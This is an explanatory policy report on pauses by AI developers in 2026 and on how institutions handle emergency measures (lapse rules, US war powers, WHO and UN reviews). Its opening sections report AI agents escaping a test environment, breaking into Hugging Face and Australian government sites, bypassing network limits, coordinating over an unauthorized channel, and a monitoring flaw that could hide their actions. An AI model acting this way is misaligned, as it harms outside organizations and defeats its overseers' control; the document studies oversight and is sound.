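Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

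OpenAI stopped research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

A second problem arose on 6 August, when OpenAI concluded from tests of an unreleased model called Astra that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development, as the framework required, and pause internal activities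 that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

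### The September pause and the shelved release

On 20 September a research model in training got around network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported.

Before resuming model training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. It made repairs, then resumed training on 1 October.

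Most accounts attribute the September escape to a configuration error, but The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reported that OpenAI could not determine the exact route. If so, the company restarted after closing every route it could find, without knowing which one the model had used.

During this pause OpenAI also shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI could easily reverse this decision by releasing the model later, but a release would have been much harder to undo.

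### Who decided, and under which rule

Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, according to a summary by AiNews. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision. The board of directors, which has a Safety and Security Committee, can reverse that decision.

It is not publicly known how far OpenAI followed this procedure. In its posts of 18 August and 1 September, it wrote "we" throughout and did not name who ordered the pauses or approved the restart of 28 August. Altman explained on X, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety work. He described a judgment by the company's leaders but did not say whether the board took part.

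| What OpenAI stopped | When | Written rule | Reported basis for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | After the July attack | None cited | Review of each workload |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August | Preparedness Framework | Move to more secure systems |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | No specific rule cited, though the Astra finding was one reason | Stricter controls |
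| Largest planned run | Until 28 August | No specific rule cited | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | None reported | Attempted break-outs by test agents, then repairs |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | None reported | No release reported |

OpenAI's most precise rule gives staff far below Altman the power to pause an activity. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November the company also had a central "Control Room", which can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

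The rule for restarting is much vaguer. Under the framework, a Critical rating means halting development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". An Alignment Forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, calls this circular, because OpenAI writes the standard and had not published it. The post argues that outsiders would learn nothing even if the company followed the procedure perfectly.

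The August restart partly supports this criticism. OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it formally rated Astra as Critical, and it announced the rating only once it considered the safeguards sufficient. In its defence, it had already tightened controls on 7 August, when a Critical rating was only a possibility. It also published some evidence on 1 September. In one set of cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. But OpenAI did not say what score would have been too low.

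On 28 September, during the 11-day pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter approach, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this when it resumed training three days later.

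InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed capability limits for all companies, which a company could exceed only after proving that its safeguards were adequate. They did not say who would enforce the limits. They suggested basing the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published scores come from tests on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

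### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July after its models had broken into outside organizations during misconfigured tests. In mid-August, according to Axios, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

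Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is voluntary, as TensorFeed notes. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February the company dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

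In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed another delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company had postponed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

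Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to begin. The blog makes the same criticism of another new rule, which requires the company to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. But the blog concedes that the delay probably happened, because the company disclosed it to investors in a prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

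### What outsiders could check

On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, published reports on the Hugging Face attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after the reports were published.

The two groups had also each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, starting the day after the company began containing its agents. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary,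 and the evaluators were not free to disclose the cuts. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

In September Amodei promised to give independent evaluators inside Anthropic the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. For example, Apollo may explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

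Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The reported terms cover what evaluators may see and publish, but none would let an evaluator stop a training run or block a restart.

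ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. In an emergency, the committee may matter more than the auditor because directors can overrule a chief executive, while an auditor can only report on one. OpenAI's board already had such a committee at the time of the July attack.

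Binding law covers only part of this activity. In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers released models, and OpenAI applies it to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when models get around oversight. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit could lead to a court order, which would legally bind OpenAI in a way that no evaluator or voluntary accord can.

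### Late notice to Australia

In June, OpenAI's models gained unauthorized access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologized and admitted that its response had been inadequate.

The delay between June and August is easier to excuse, because OpenAI found many incidents only when it reviewed past model activity after the Hugging Face attack. By 23 October it had informed more than 100 organizations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review does not explain why Australia had to wait at least ten more days after OpenAI knew. By 10 September the company had restarted its largest run and begun releasing Astra, so the Australian government had no chance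 to object first.

No treaty like the 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents obliged OpenAI to tell Australia.

### What does not carry over to a body owned by states

A company's pause affects shareholders who mostly share an interest in a return on their money. OpenAI said its autumn pause set it back against competitors, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Governments that owned a laboratory together would have more varied interests. Some might want a model for defence or medical research, while others might fear being the next victim if a model escaped.

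Companies can also change their rules quickly. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August while it was deciding whether to resume training under it. The head of a treaty organization could not change its rules alone, and member states can take years to agree on changes, as they did with the International Health Regulations. A slower process would make it harder for the head to loosen a limit during a crisis, but also harder to fix a rule that a new kind of model had made useless.

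An international organization would probably face less outside legal pressure than an AI company, too. California can sue OpenAI, and investors can sue Anthropic if its prospectus is false. An international organization usually has immunity from national courts and sells no shares. If its agents broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital might have no way to bring a claim unless the member states had waived that immunity or set up another process.

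## Whether emergency measures should lapse or continue when member states do not decide

When member states cannot agree on whether to keep an emergency measure, the outcome depends on the organization's default rule. A lapse rule ends the measure unless the political body votes to keep it, while a continuation rule keeps it in force unless that body votes to end it. The WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, whereas the IEA's oil-sharing measures go ahead unless a special majority of governments stops them.

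### How the default changes the result of a vote

Suppose an organization has 20 members and needs a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, for any decision. Nine members want to keep an emergency measure and 11 want to end it. Neither side has 14 votes, so the measure ends under a lapse rule and stays in force under a continuation rule.

| Members who want to keep the measure | Lapse rule | Continuation rule |
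|---|---|---|
| 14 to 20 | Stays | Stays |
| 7 to 13 | Ends | Stays |
| 0 to 6 | Ends | Ends |

A decision needs 14 of the 20 members, so any seven can block it. Seven opponents can therefore end a measure that 13 members support under a lapse rule, and seven supporters can preserve a measure that 13 members oppose under a continuation rule. The default also affects how a head behaves before the vote, because a head who wants to keep a measure needs 14 governments under a lapse rule but only seven under a continuation rule.

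If a simple majority of 11 is enough, the measure in the example ends under both rules. The default then matters only when neither side has a majority, such as when the members split ten to ten. If the rules require 11 votes in favour however many members abstain, a vote of ten to seven with three abstentions also leaves the matter undecided. If 11 members must be present for a valid vote, ten can prevent one by staying away.

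Whoever controls the agenda can produce the same result by not holding a vote. *House votes to limit Trump’s Iran war powers in remarkable rebuke* (DeChalus, Ferris and Kim, 2026) reported that Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives abruptly cancelled a vote on the Iran war on 21 May, when absences meant they were about to lose it.

### A 60-day limit on war

American law offers the best-documented tests of both defaults, lapse and continuation. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Richard Nixon's veto, to limit wars that it had not authorized. According to GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president must withdraw US forces from hostilities within 60 days of reporting them to Congress, or of the date when a report was due. The limit does not apply if Congress authorizes the operation, extends the period by law or cannot physically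 meet because of an attack on the country. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely. If Congress does nothing, the operation should therefore end.

The United States began its war with Iran on 28 February 2026. President Donald Trump reported it to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the deadline for Congress to authorize it. Congress did not do so, but six attempts to stop the war had also failed by the end of April, according to Defense One (2026).

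On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on 7 April. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, found this hard to accept. The law also applies when fighting is clearly imminent, and the US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April and had disabled an Iranian ship by gunfire on 19 April. Within days of Trump's letter, American and Iranian forces were shooting at each other again.

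Opponents of the war then needed a majority to stop it, although the 60-day limit should have made that unnecessary. The House voted to withdraw US forces on 3 June, by 215 votes to 208. The Senate agreed on 23 June, by 50 to 48, the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution, according to Reuters' *US Senate votes to halt Iran war in latest rebuke of Trump* (2026). A White House official said the vote had no legal force and that the resolution had passed only because two Republicans were absent, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The Senate rejected another resolution in September, by 50 to 49, according to Reuters' *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026).

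The war was still going on in late November, when Democrats had already won control of both chambers for the following year. Anderson (2026) calculated in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they would still lack the votes to override a presidential veto. The law was written to make military action lapse without congressional approval, but in practice the action continued without it.

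The deadline failed mainly because the president decided for himself whether the 60 days were still running. Courts have dismissed earlier lawsuits over the deadline without ruling on whether a president had broken it. Bill Clinton's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days, and Barack Obama's in Libya also passed the limit, as the Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act’s constitutionality* recounts. Anderson nevertheless thinks the deadline has some effect, because presidents adjust the pace and scale of operations so they can claim to comply. Trump did not simply ignore the deadline, which supports this view, although no one can know how he would have fought the war without one.

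A deadline is easier to enforce when the measure is a legal permission. If a head's spending authority expires on Friday, the bank or the finance office can refuse a payment on Monday. But a military operation continues until someone orders the troops to leave.

### Emergencies that the president renews

In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four old national emergencies were still in force, one of them from the banking crisis of 1933, according to Becky Little on History.com. Nobody had ended them, and no rule made them expire. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. Under the Act, a future emergency would lapse on its anniversary unless the president gave notice that it would continue. Congress could also end one at any time by a majority vote of both chambers, without the president's signature.

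The Supreme Court undermined the second limit in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. The House had overruled officials who wanted to let a man facing deportation stay in the country, using a legislative veto, which let Congress cancel an official decision without passing a law. The Court held that such a vote changed the law, so both chambers had to pass it and send it to the president, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* explains. Congress amended the emergencies act to match the ruling in 1985, according to the notes that GovInfo publishes with the text. The White House has used the ruling against the 2026 votes on Iran.

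Since then, a president has been able to veto a resolution that would end an emergency. Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto, so if everyone votes, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives can keep the emergency in force.

Trump declared an emergency in February 2019 to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress refused him the full amount he wanted. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182, and the Senate by 59 to 41, with several Republicans voting in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, a majority but 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed. The emergency lasted until President Joe Biden ended it in January 2021.

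The annual expiry made no difference either, because the president who used the powers could also renew them. An expiry date restrains an official only if someone else must approve the renewal. The WHO's Director-General also renews his own recommendations, but only up to a fixed limit.

### How renewals become routine

President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. Presidents have renewed it every year since. The Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, gives November 2025 as the most recent renewal.

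That case is typical. Manne and Weinberger (2020), in *Trust the Process*, counted 34 active emergencies and thought all but four could hardly be called emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* later counted 48. The renewal notices show little sign of reconsideration. In 2024 Biden extended the emergency declared after the September 2001 attacks on the ground that "the terrorist threat continues" (CounselStack, *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*).

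The 1976 act also directs Congress to meet every six months to consider whether to end each emergency. Congress had never done so before the dispute over the border wall, according to a report by congressional researchers that Manne and Weinberger quote. An emergency continued whether or not Congress held these reviews.

The figures show that a yearly renewal can fail as a review, but they do not prove that the underlying measures are mistaken. Many of these emergencies provide the legal basis for sanctions, and most members of Congress may be content to keep them. Requiring a legislature to vote on renewal does not necessarily solve the problem. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation in 1948. Its Basic Law limits each emergency to a year, but parliament can renew it indefinitely by a simple majority.

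### Ackerman's rising majorities

In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, an American legal scholar, proposed that emergency powers to detain suspects after a terrorist attack should become harder to renew each time. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not in session. The emergency would then end unless a majority of legislators approved it for two or three months. Another two months would require 60% of the vote, the next two months 70%, and every later renewal 80%.

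The following table applies this plan to an organization with 20 members, taking two months as the length of the first approval.

| Vote | Votes needed | Members who can block |
|---|---|---|
| After two weeks at most | 11 | 10 |
| Two months later | 12 | 9 |
| Four months later | 14 | 7 |
| Six months later, and every two months after that | 16 | 5 |

A measure with nine supporters would fail at the first vote. One with 13 steady supporters would pass the first two and fail the third, so it would last about four and a half months.

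Ackerman thought frequent votes would keep people from treating an emergency as normal. Rising thresholds would also give legislators a respectable way to change sides, since someone who had voted for the emergency twice could say it had gone on long enough. An executive that knew it would soon need its opponents' support would have a reason to use its powers mildly. Because legislators cannot judge a renewal if the executive controls all the information, Ackerman wanted opposition parties to have a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency.

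He also anticipated an evasion like the one in the Iran war, in which an executive claims that an emergency has ended and later starts another. After an emergency expired, the threshold for declaring a new one would start at the level the old one had reached and fall gradually. If a vote requiring 80% had failed, the executive would need 80% to declare a new emergency immediately, or 70% after two months.

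The plan assumes that the danger usually fades with time, which is often untrue of epidemics. If the WHO's members had needed to renew the Ebola emergency of May 2026 on this schedule, they would have reached the 80% vote around the end of November. Five of 20 members could then have ended the emergency while cases were still rising. Ackerman expected repeated attacks to produce large majorities by themselves, but in an international organization a few governments may want to end a measure for their own reasons, such as reviving tourism.

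South Africa's constitution uses a milder version. Parliament can first extend a state of emergency by a majority vote, but later extensions require 60%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead relied on a disaster law that let a minister extend the measures a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it kept them in force for about two years. A strict rule for one kind of emergency may therefore encourage an executive to use a different power with a weaker rule.

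### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Governments can also choose a default to get around a veto. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in return. The United States and its European allies worried that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Under the Council's resolution 2231, therefore, if a party to the agreement complained of serious violations, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. This process is known as "snapback".

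France, Germany and the United Kingdom made such a complaint on 28 August 2025. They had to act before 18 October, when the right to restore the sanctions in this way would expire. The resolution guaranteed a vote by requiring the Council's president to put forward a text if nobody else did. South Korea, which held the presidency, proposed a text to keep the sanctions lifted and abstained in the vote on it.

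On 19 September Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for the text, which needed nine votes to pass. UN News reported two abstentions and nine votes against, including those of France, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the nuclear agreement and the resolution by six months to leave time for diplomacy. That text failed by the same margin (United Nations, 2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September. According to *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (Massoud, 2025), they included an arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans, and restrictions on missile development and nuclear technology.

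Nine votes would also have been enough to impose new sanctions if no permanent member had vetoed them, but Russia and China could have done so. The default therefore allowed a majority to get its way, whereas in the American cases it allowed a president to keep a measure that majorities in both chambers had voted to end.

Under the same mechanism, France alone could have vetoed the text and brought the sanctions back even if the Council's other 14 members had voted to keep them lifted. Lifting the restored sanctions now requires the usual nine votes and no veto from France, the United Kingdom or the United States.

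The automatic rule also shifted the dispute to whether anyone had properly triggered it. Russia and China maintained that the European complaint was invalid. When the United States claimed to trigger the same mechanism in 2020, most Council members replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the nuclear agreement in 2018. A default rule determines the outcome if a vote fails, but governments that reject that outcome may still refuse to carry it out.

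### Which mistake is worse, and which can be corrected

Under a lapse rule, those who want to keep a measure must persuade member states to renew it. They usually include the head of the organization, who has the staff and information to make the case and a strong reason to call a meeting before the deadline. The rule forces a debate and makes it harder to turn a temporary power into a permanent one. But if seven of 20 governments can block renewal, they can end a measure that the others need, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes.

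A continuation rule protects a measure from such bargaining. It also suits an organization whose assembly meets once a year, or whose members need time to consult their parliaments. But it lets a minority keep the measure in force, and it gives a head who wants the measure to continue little reason to call a meeting.

Lowering the voting threshold reduces both problems. If 11 of 20 votes can renew or end a measure, a small minority can neither stop it nor preserve it. But governments often insist on larger majorities because they fear losing important votes, and then it matters a great deal whether the measure lapses or continues by default.

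The choice between a lapse rule and a continuation rule depends on which mistake would do more harm, and that depends partly on how long each mistake would last. Suppose that ending a measure too early would do 10 units of harm a month and that members would need a month to restore it, for a total of 10 units. Keeping the measure too long would do only 2 units of harm a month, but its opponents would need a year to gather 14 votes, for a total of 24. If both mistakes are equally likely, a lapse rule is better, even though ending the measure too early does five times as much harm each month. If restoring the measure took three months, ending it too early would do 30 units of harm, and a continuation rule would be better.

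Governments rarely have such numbers when making real decisions, but they can often tell which mistake they could undo. An organization can lift an unnecessary travel warning or resume a paused AI training run, although it cannot recover the lost time. But the Security Council could not reverse the withdrawal of UN troops from Sinai in 1967.

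## Independent reviews of emergency leadership

An independent review can examine whether the head of an organization was right to take an emergency measure, or failed to act when action was needed. A vote on the measure decides only whether it continues, and if the head did not act, there is nothing to vote on. Unlike ratification, a review does not change anyone's legal position, so a panel's praise or criticism does not affect whether an act was authorized or remains in force.

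### Swine flu and the vaccine makers

In April 2009 Margaret Chan, then the WHO's Director-General, declared the first PHEIC, over a new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu). In June she raised the WHO's separate pandemic scale to its highest level, Phase 6, which activated some governments' advance contracts with vaccine manufacturers. The pandemic was milder than many experts had feared, and critics alleged that the WHO had exaggerated it to enrich the manufacturers.

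In January 2010 the Executive Board asked Chan how to assess the response and accepted her proposal for a Review Committee under the International Health Regulations. Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired it, and many of the other members were national health officials. The committee heard witnesses in public. According to its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (WHO, 2011), the WHO gave members "unfettered access to internal documents", although they signed non-disclosure agreements to see confidential legal papers.

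The committee found "no evidence of malfeasance" and no sign that companies had influenced or tried to influence the WHO's decisions. It concluded that the WHO had delayed Phase 6 until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. It insisted on judging officials by what they knew at the time. In a study of 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. Governments had to order vaccine long before anyone knew how severe the pandemic would be.

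The committee was more critical of the WHO's secrecy. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, but the WHO did not publish their names or these interests until the pandemic ended in August 2010. The WHO had also changed descriptions of a pandemic on its website without explanation and consulted only part of the Emergency Committee before raising the alert from Phase 4 to Phase 5.

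The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly held its own inquiry into the same suspicions. WHO officials answered its questions, but Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal note that it could not have punished them for refusing. Its resolution of June 2010 called for more transparency and did not accuse the WHO of malfeasance. The WHO had no part in choosing these investigators, so their result lends some support to Fineberg's, although they had much less access to documents.

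### The late Ebola declaration of 2014

Chan declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August 2014, almost five months after the outbreak took hold, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). In January 2015 the Executive Board asked for an assessment by outside experts, and in March Chan set up a six-member panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former chief executive of the charity Oxfam GB. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Ebola Interim Assessment Panel 8 May 2015 [First Report]* (2015) lists the heads of the Congo's national biomedical institute and Nigeria's Ebola operations centre among the panel's members. The panel read reports, interviewed senior WHO staff and visited the three worst-affected countries.

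In its final report, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the Ebola emergency. It said that such a declaration requires "independent and courageous decision-making", which had been absent in the early months. The causes it listed included unreliable data, reluctance to challenge governments, concern about damage to the affected countries' trade, and earlier criticism of the WHO for declaring an emergency over swine flu. Fineberg's committee had largely defended the swine flu declaration, but the criticism still made officials cautious.

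The panel could not say why early warnings had failed. Experienced staff had reported that the outbreak was serious, but either their messages did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not recognize their importance. To judge the leadership, reviewers need to know which happened. Leaked WHO emails suggest that at least some senior officials had considered declaring an emergency. The press reported on the emails in March 2015, the month the panel began work.

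Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) also pointed out that, because the panel concentrated on the declaration of an emergency, it did not explain why Chan had not convened an Emergency Committee over Ebola before August. She could have convened one without declaring an emergency, as she had done nine times over MERS, a respiratory disease.

### Eight days in January 2020

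In May 2020 the World Health Assembly called for an independent evaluation of the response to COVID-19. Tedros chose two co-chairs, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and the former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. They selected the other 11 members of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response themselves, and said they would have full access to the WHO's internal documents and emails.

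In January 2021 the panel told the Executive Board that the WHO should have acted faster and more decisively, but attributed the failings largely to the organization's weak position, according to Sözcü's *DSÖ'ye corona salgını eleştirisi*. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, the panel's final report that May, concluded that the outbreak in Wuhan had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January 2020, when the Emergency Committee first met. The committee's members were divided, and Tedros waited for it to meet again before declaring the emergency on 30 January.

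The panel thought governments had lost more time than the WHO, because many did little in February despite the declaration. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal object that the panel treated governments as having the main duties and recommended more power for the WHO without asking how it should be held accountable for using that power. Their objection is largely fair, but the panel did judge Tedros's most important decision and dated its delay to within days.

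The panel also proposed that future Directors-General serve a single seven-year term, so that they would not need governments' votes for re-election. This would make it easier for a head to declare an emergency that a powerful country opposed. It would also remove one of the few ways governments have to penalize a head who performs badly.

### A standing committee with two roles

The WHO's emergencies programme has also had a permanent reviewer since 2016, the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee. The committee measures the programme against performance indicators, publishes its recommendations with the progress made on each, and reports to member states. It also advises the Director-General.

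The IOAC's verdict on COVID-19 was much more favourable than Clark and Johnson Sirleaf's, although both reported in May 2021. Its chair told the Assembly that the WHO had "maintained, and indeed strengthened, its leadership position" and that Tedros was committed to the committee's recommendations (Harvey, 2021, *IOAC Statement At The Seventy-Fourth World Health Assembly*). Advisers who work with the head of an organization for years may come to see events as he does. But the committee has also contradicted Tedros, as in May 2026, when it was more worried than he was about staff cuts.

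### Fukushima and Sri Lanka

The IAEA published its main report on Fukushima in August 2015. It appeared under the name of Yukiya Amano, the Director General who had led the agency during the accident, although about 180 experts from more than 40 countries contributed. The report dealt mostly with the plant, the operator and the Japanese authorities. Amano wrote in the foreword that a major cause of the accident was the widespread belief in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable.

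The report examined the agency itself much less closely. It noted that forecasting how an accident might develop had not been part of the agency's role in March 2011. This was Amano's own defence, and the report did not seriously test whether he could have published more analysis within his existing powers. The many outside experts made the technical findings more credible, but the report was still not an independent review of his leadership.

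The UN's inquiry into its own conduct in Sri Lanka was harsher. In the last months of the civil war, January to May 2009, government forces shelled areas where hundreds of thousands of civilians were trapped, and tens of thousands may have died. UN staff collected casualty figures, but senior officials did not publish them, partly because they feared losing access for aid workers. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon did not use Article 99 to bring the war before the Security Council, and the Council never put it on its formal agenda.

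Ban later appointed an internal panel led by Charles Petrie, a former UN official. In November 2012 the panel reported a "systemic failure". Staff in Colombo had not seen preventing civilian deaths as their responsibility, and their superiors in New York had not corrected them. Officials had also told governments what they thought governments wanted to hear. Ban published the report with some passages blacked out.

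No court or vote could have produced such a finding, because the UN had failed mostly by not speaking out. Ban responded in 2013 with Human Rights Up Front, an initiative meant to make staff raise the alarm earlier. In 2019 another UN inquiry, by the former Guatemalan foreign minister Gert Rosenthal, found a similar systemic failure by the UN in Myanmar, where the army had driven out more than 700,000 Rohingya.

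### How independent the reviewers were

The head under review chose at least some of the reviewers in all six cases.

| Review | Requested by | Members chosen by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 2011 | Executive Board, on Chan's proposal | Chan | Internal documents and public hearings |
| Ebola, 2015 | Executive Board | Chan | Reports, interviews and field visits |
| COVID-19, 2021 | World Health Assembly | Tedros chose the co-chairs, who chose the rest | Internal documents and interviews |
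| WHO standing committee, since 2016 | Permanent body | Director-General | Performance data and its own inquiries |
| Fukushima, 2015 | Amano | Amano and his staff | The agency's records and data from Japan |
| Sri Lanka, 2012 | Ban | Ban | Internal documents and interviews |

Other ties were less visible. John Mackenzie, who had chaired the Emergency Committee during the swine flu pandemic, was at first a member of the committee that reviewed its work. He had to resign from the review committee, and he also gave evidence as a witness. The WHO's own Evaluation Office supported Stocking's panel, according to UNEG, the network of UN evaluation offices.

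Chan responded in person to a draft of Fineberg's report in March 2011, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Fourth IHR Review Committee* (2011). This was less of a problem because the committee had published the draft and invited governments to comment too. The head of an organization should be able to correct errors, as long as others can see what changed.

Appointment by the head did not make every panel lenient, since Stocking and Petrie both condemned organizations whose leaders had chosen them. Its effect is easier to see in what the panels left out. The Stocking panel's *Report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* blamed no individuals, as the Los Angeles Times observed, although it criticized a decision that the Regulations assign to one person. Panels may avoid naming people so that staff will speak freely, which is reasonable, but a head's own decisions cannot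 be assessed without identifying the head.

### What happened to the recommendations

Many recommendations were too general to check or were addressed to nearly 200 governments at once, so it is hard to count how many were carried out. Fineberg's committee made 15, including one for a contingency fund of at least $100 million within two years. Five years after the pandemic, Fineberg said he knew of no steps towards it, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. The Assembly created the fund only in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic.

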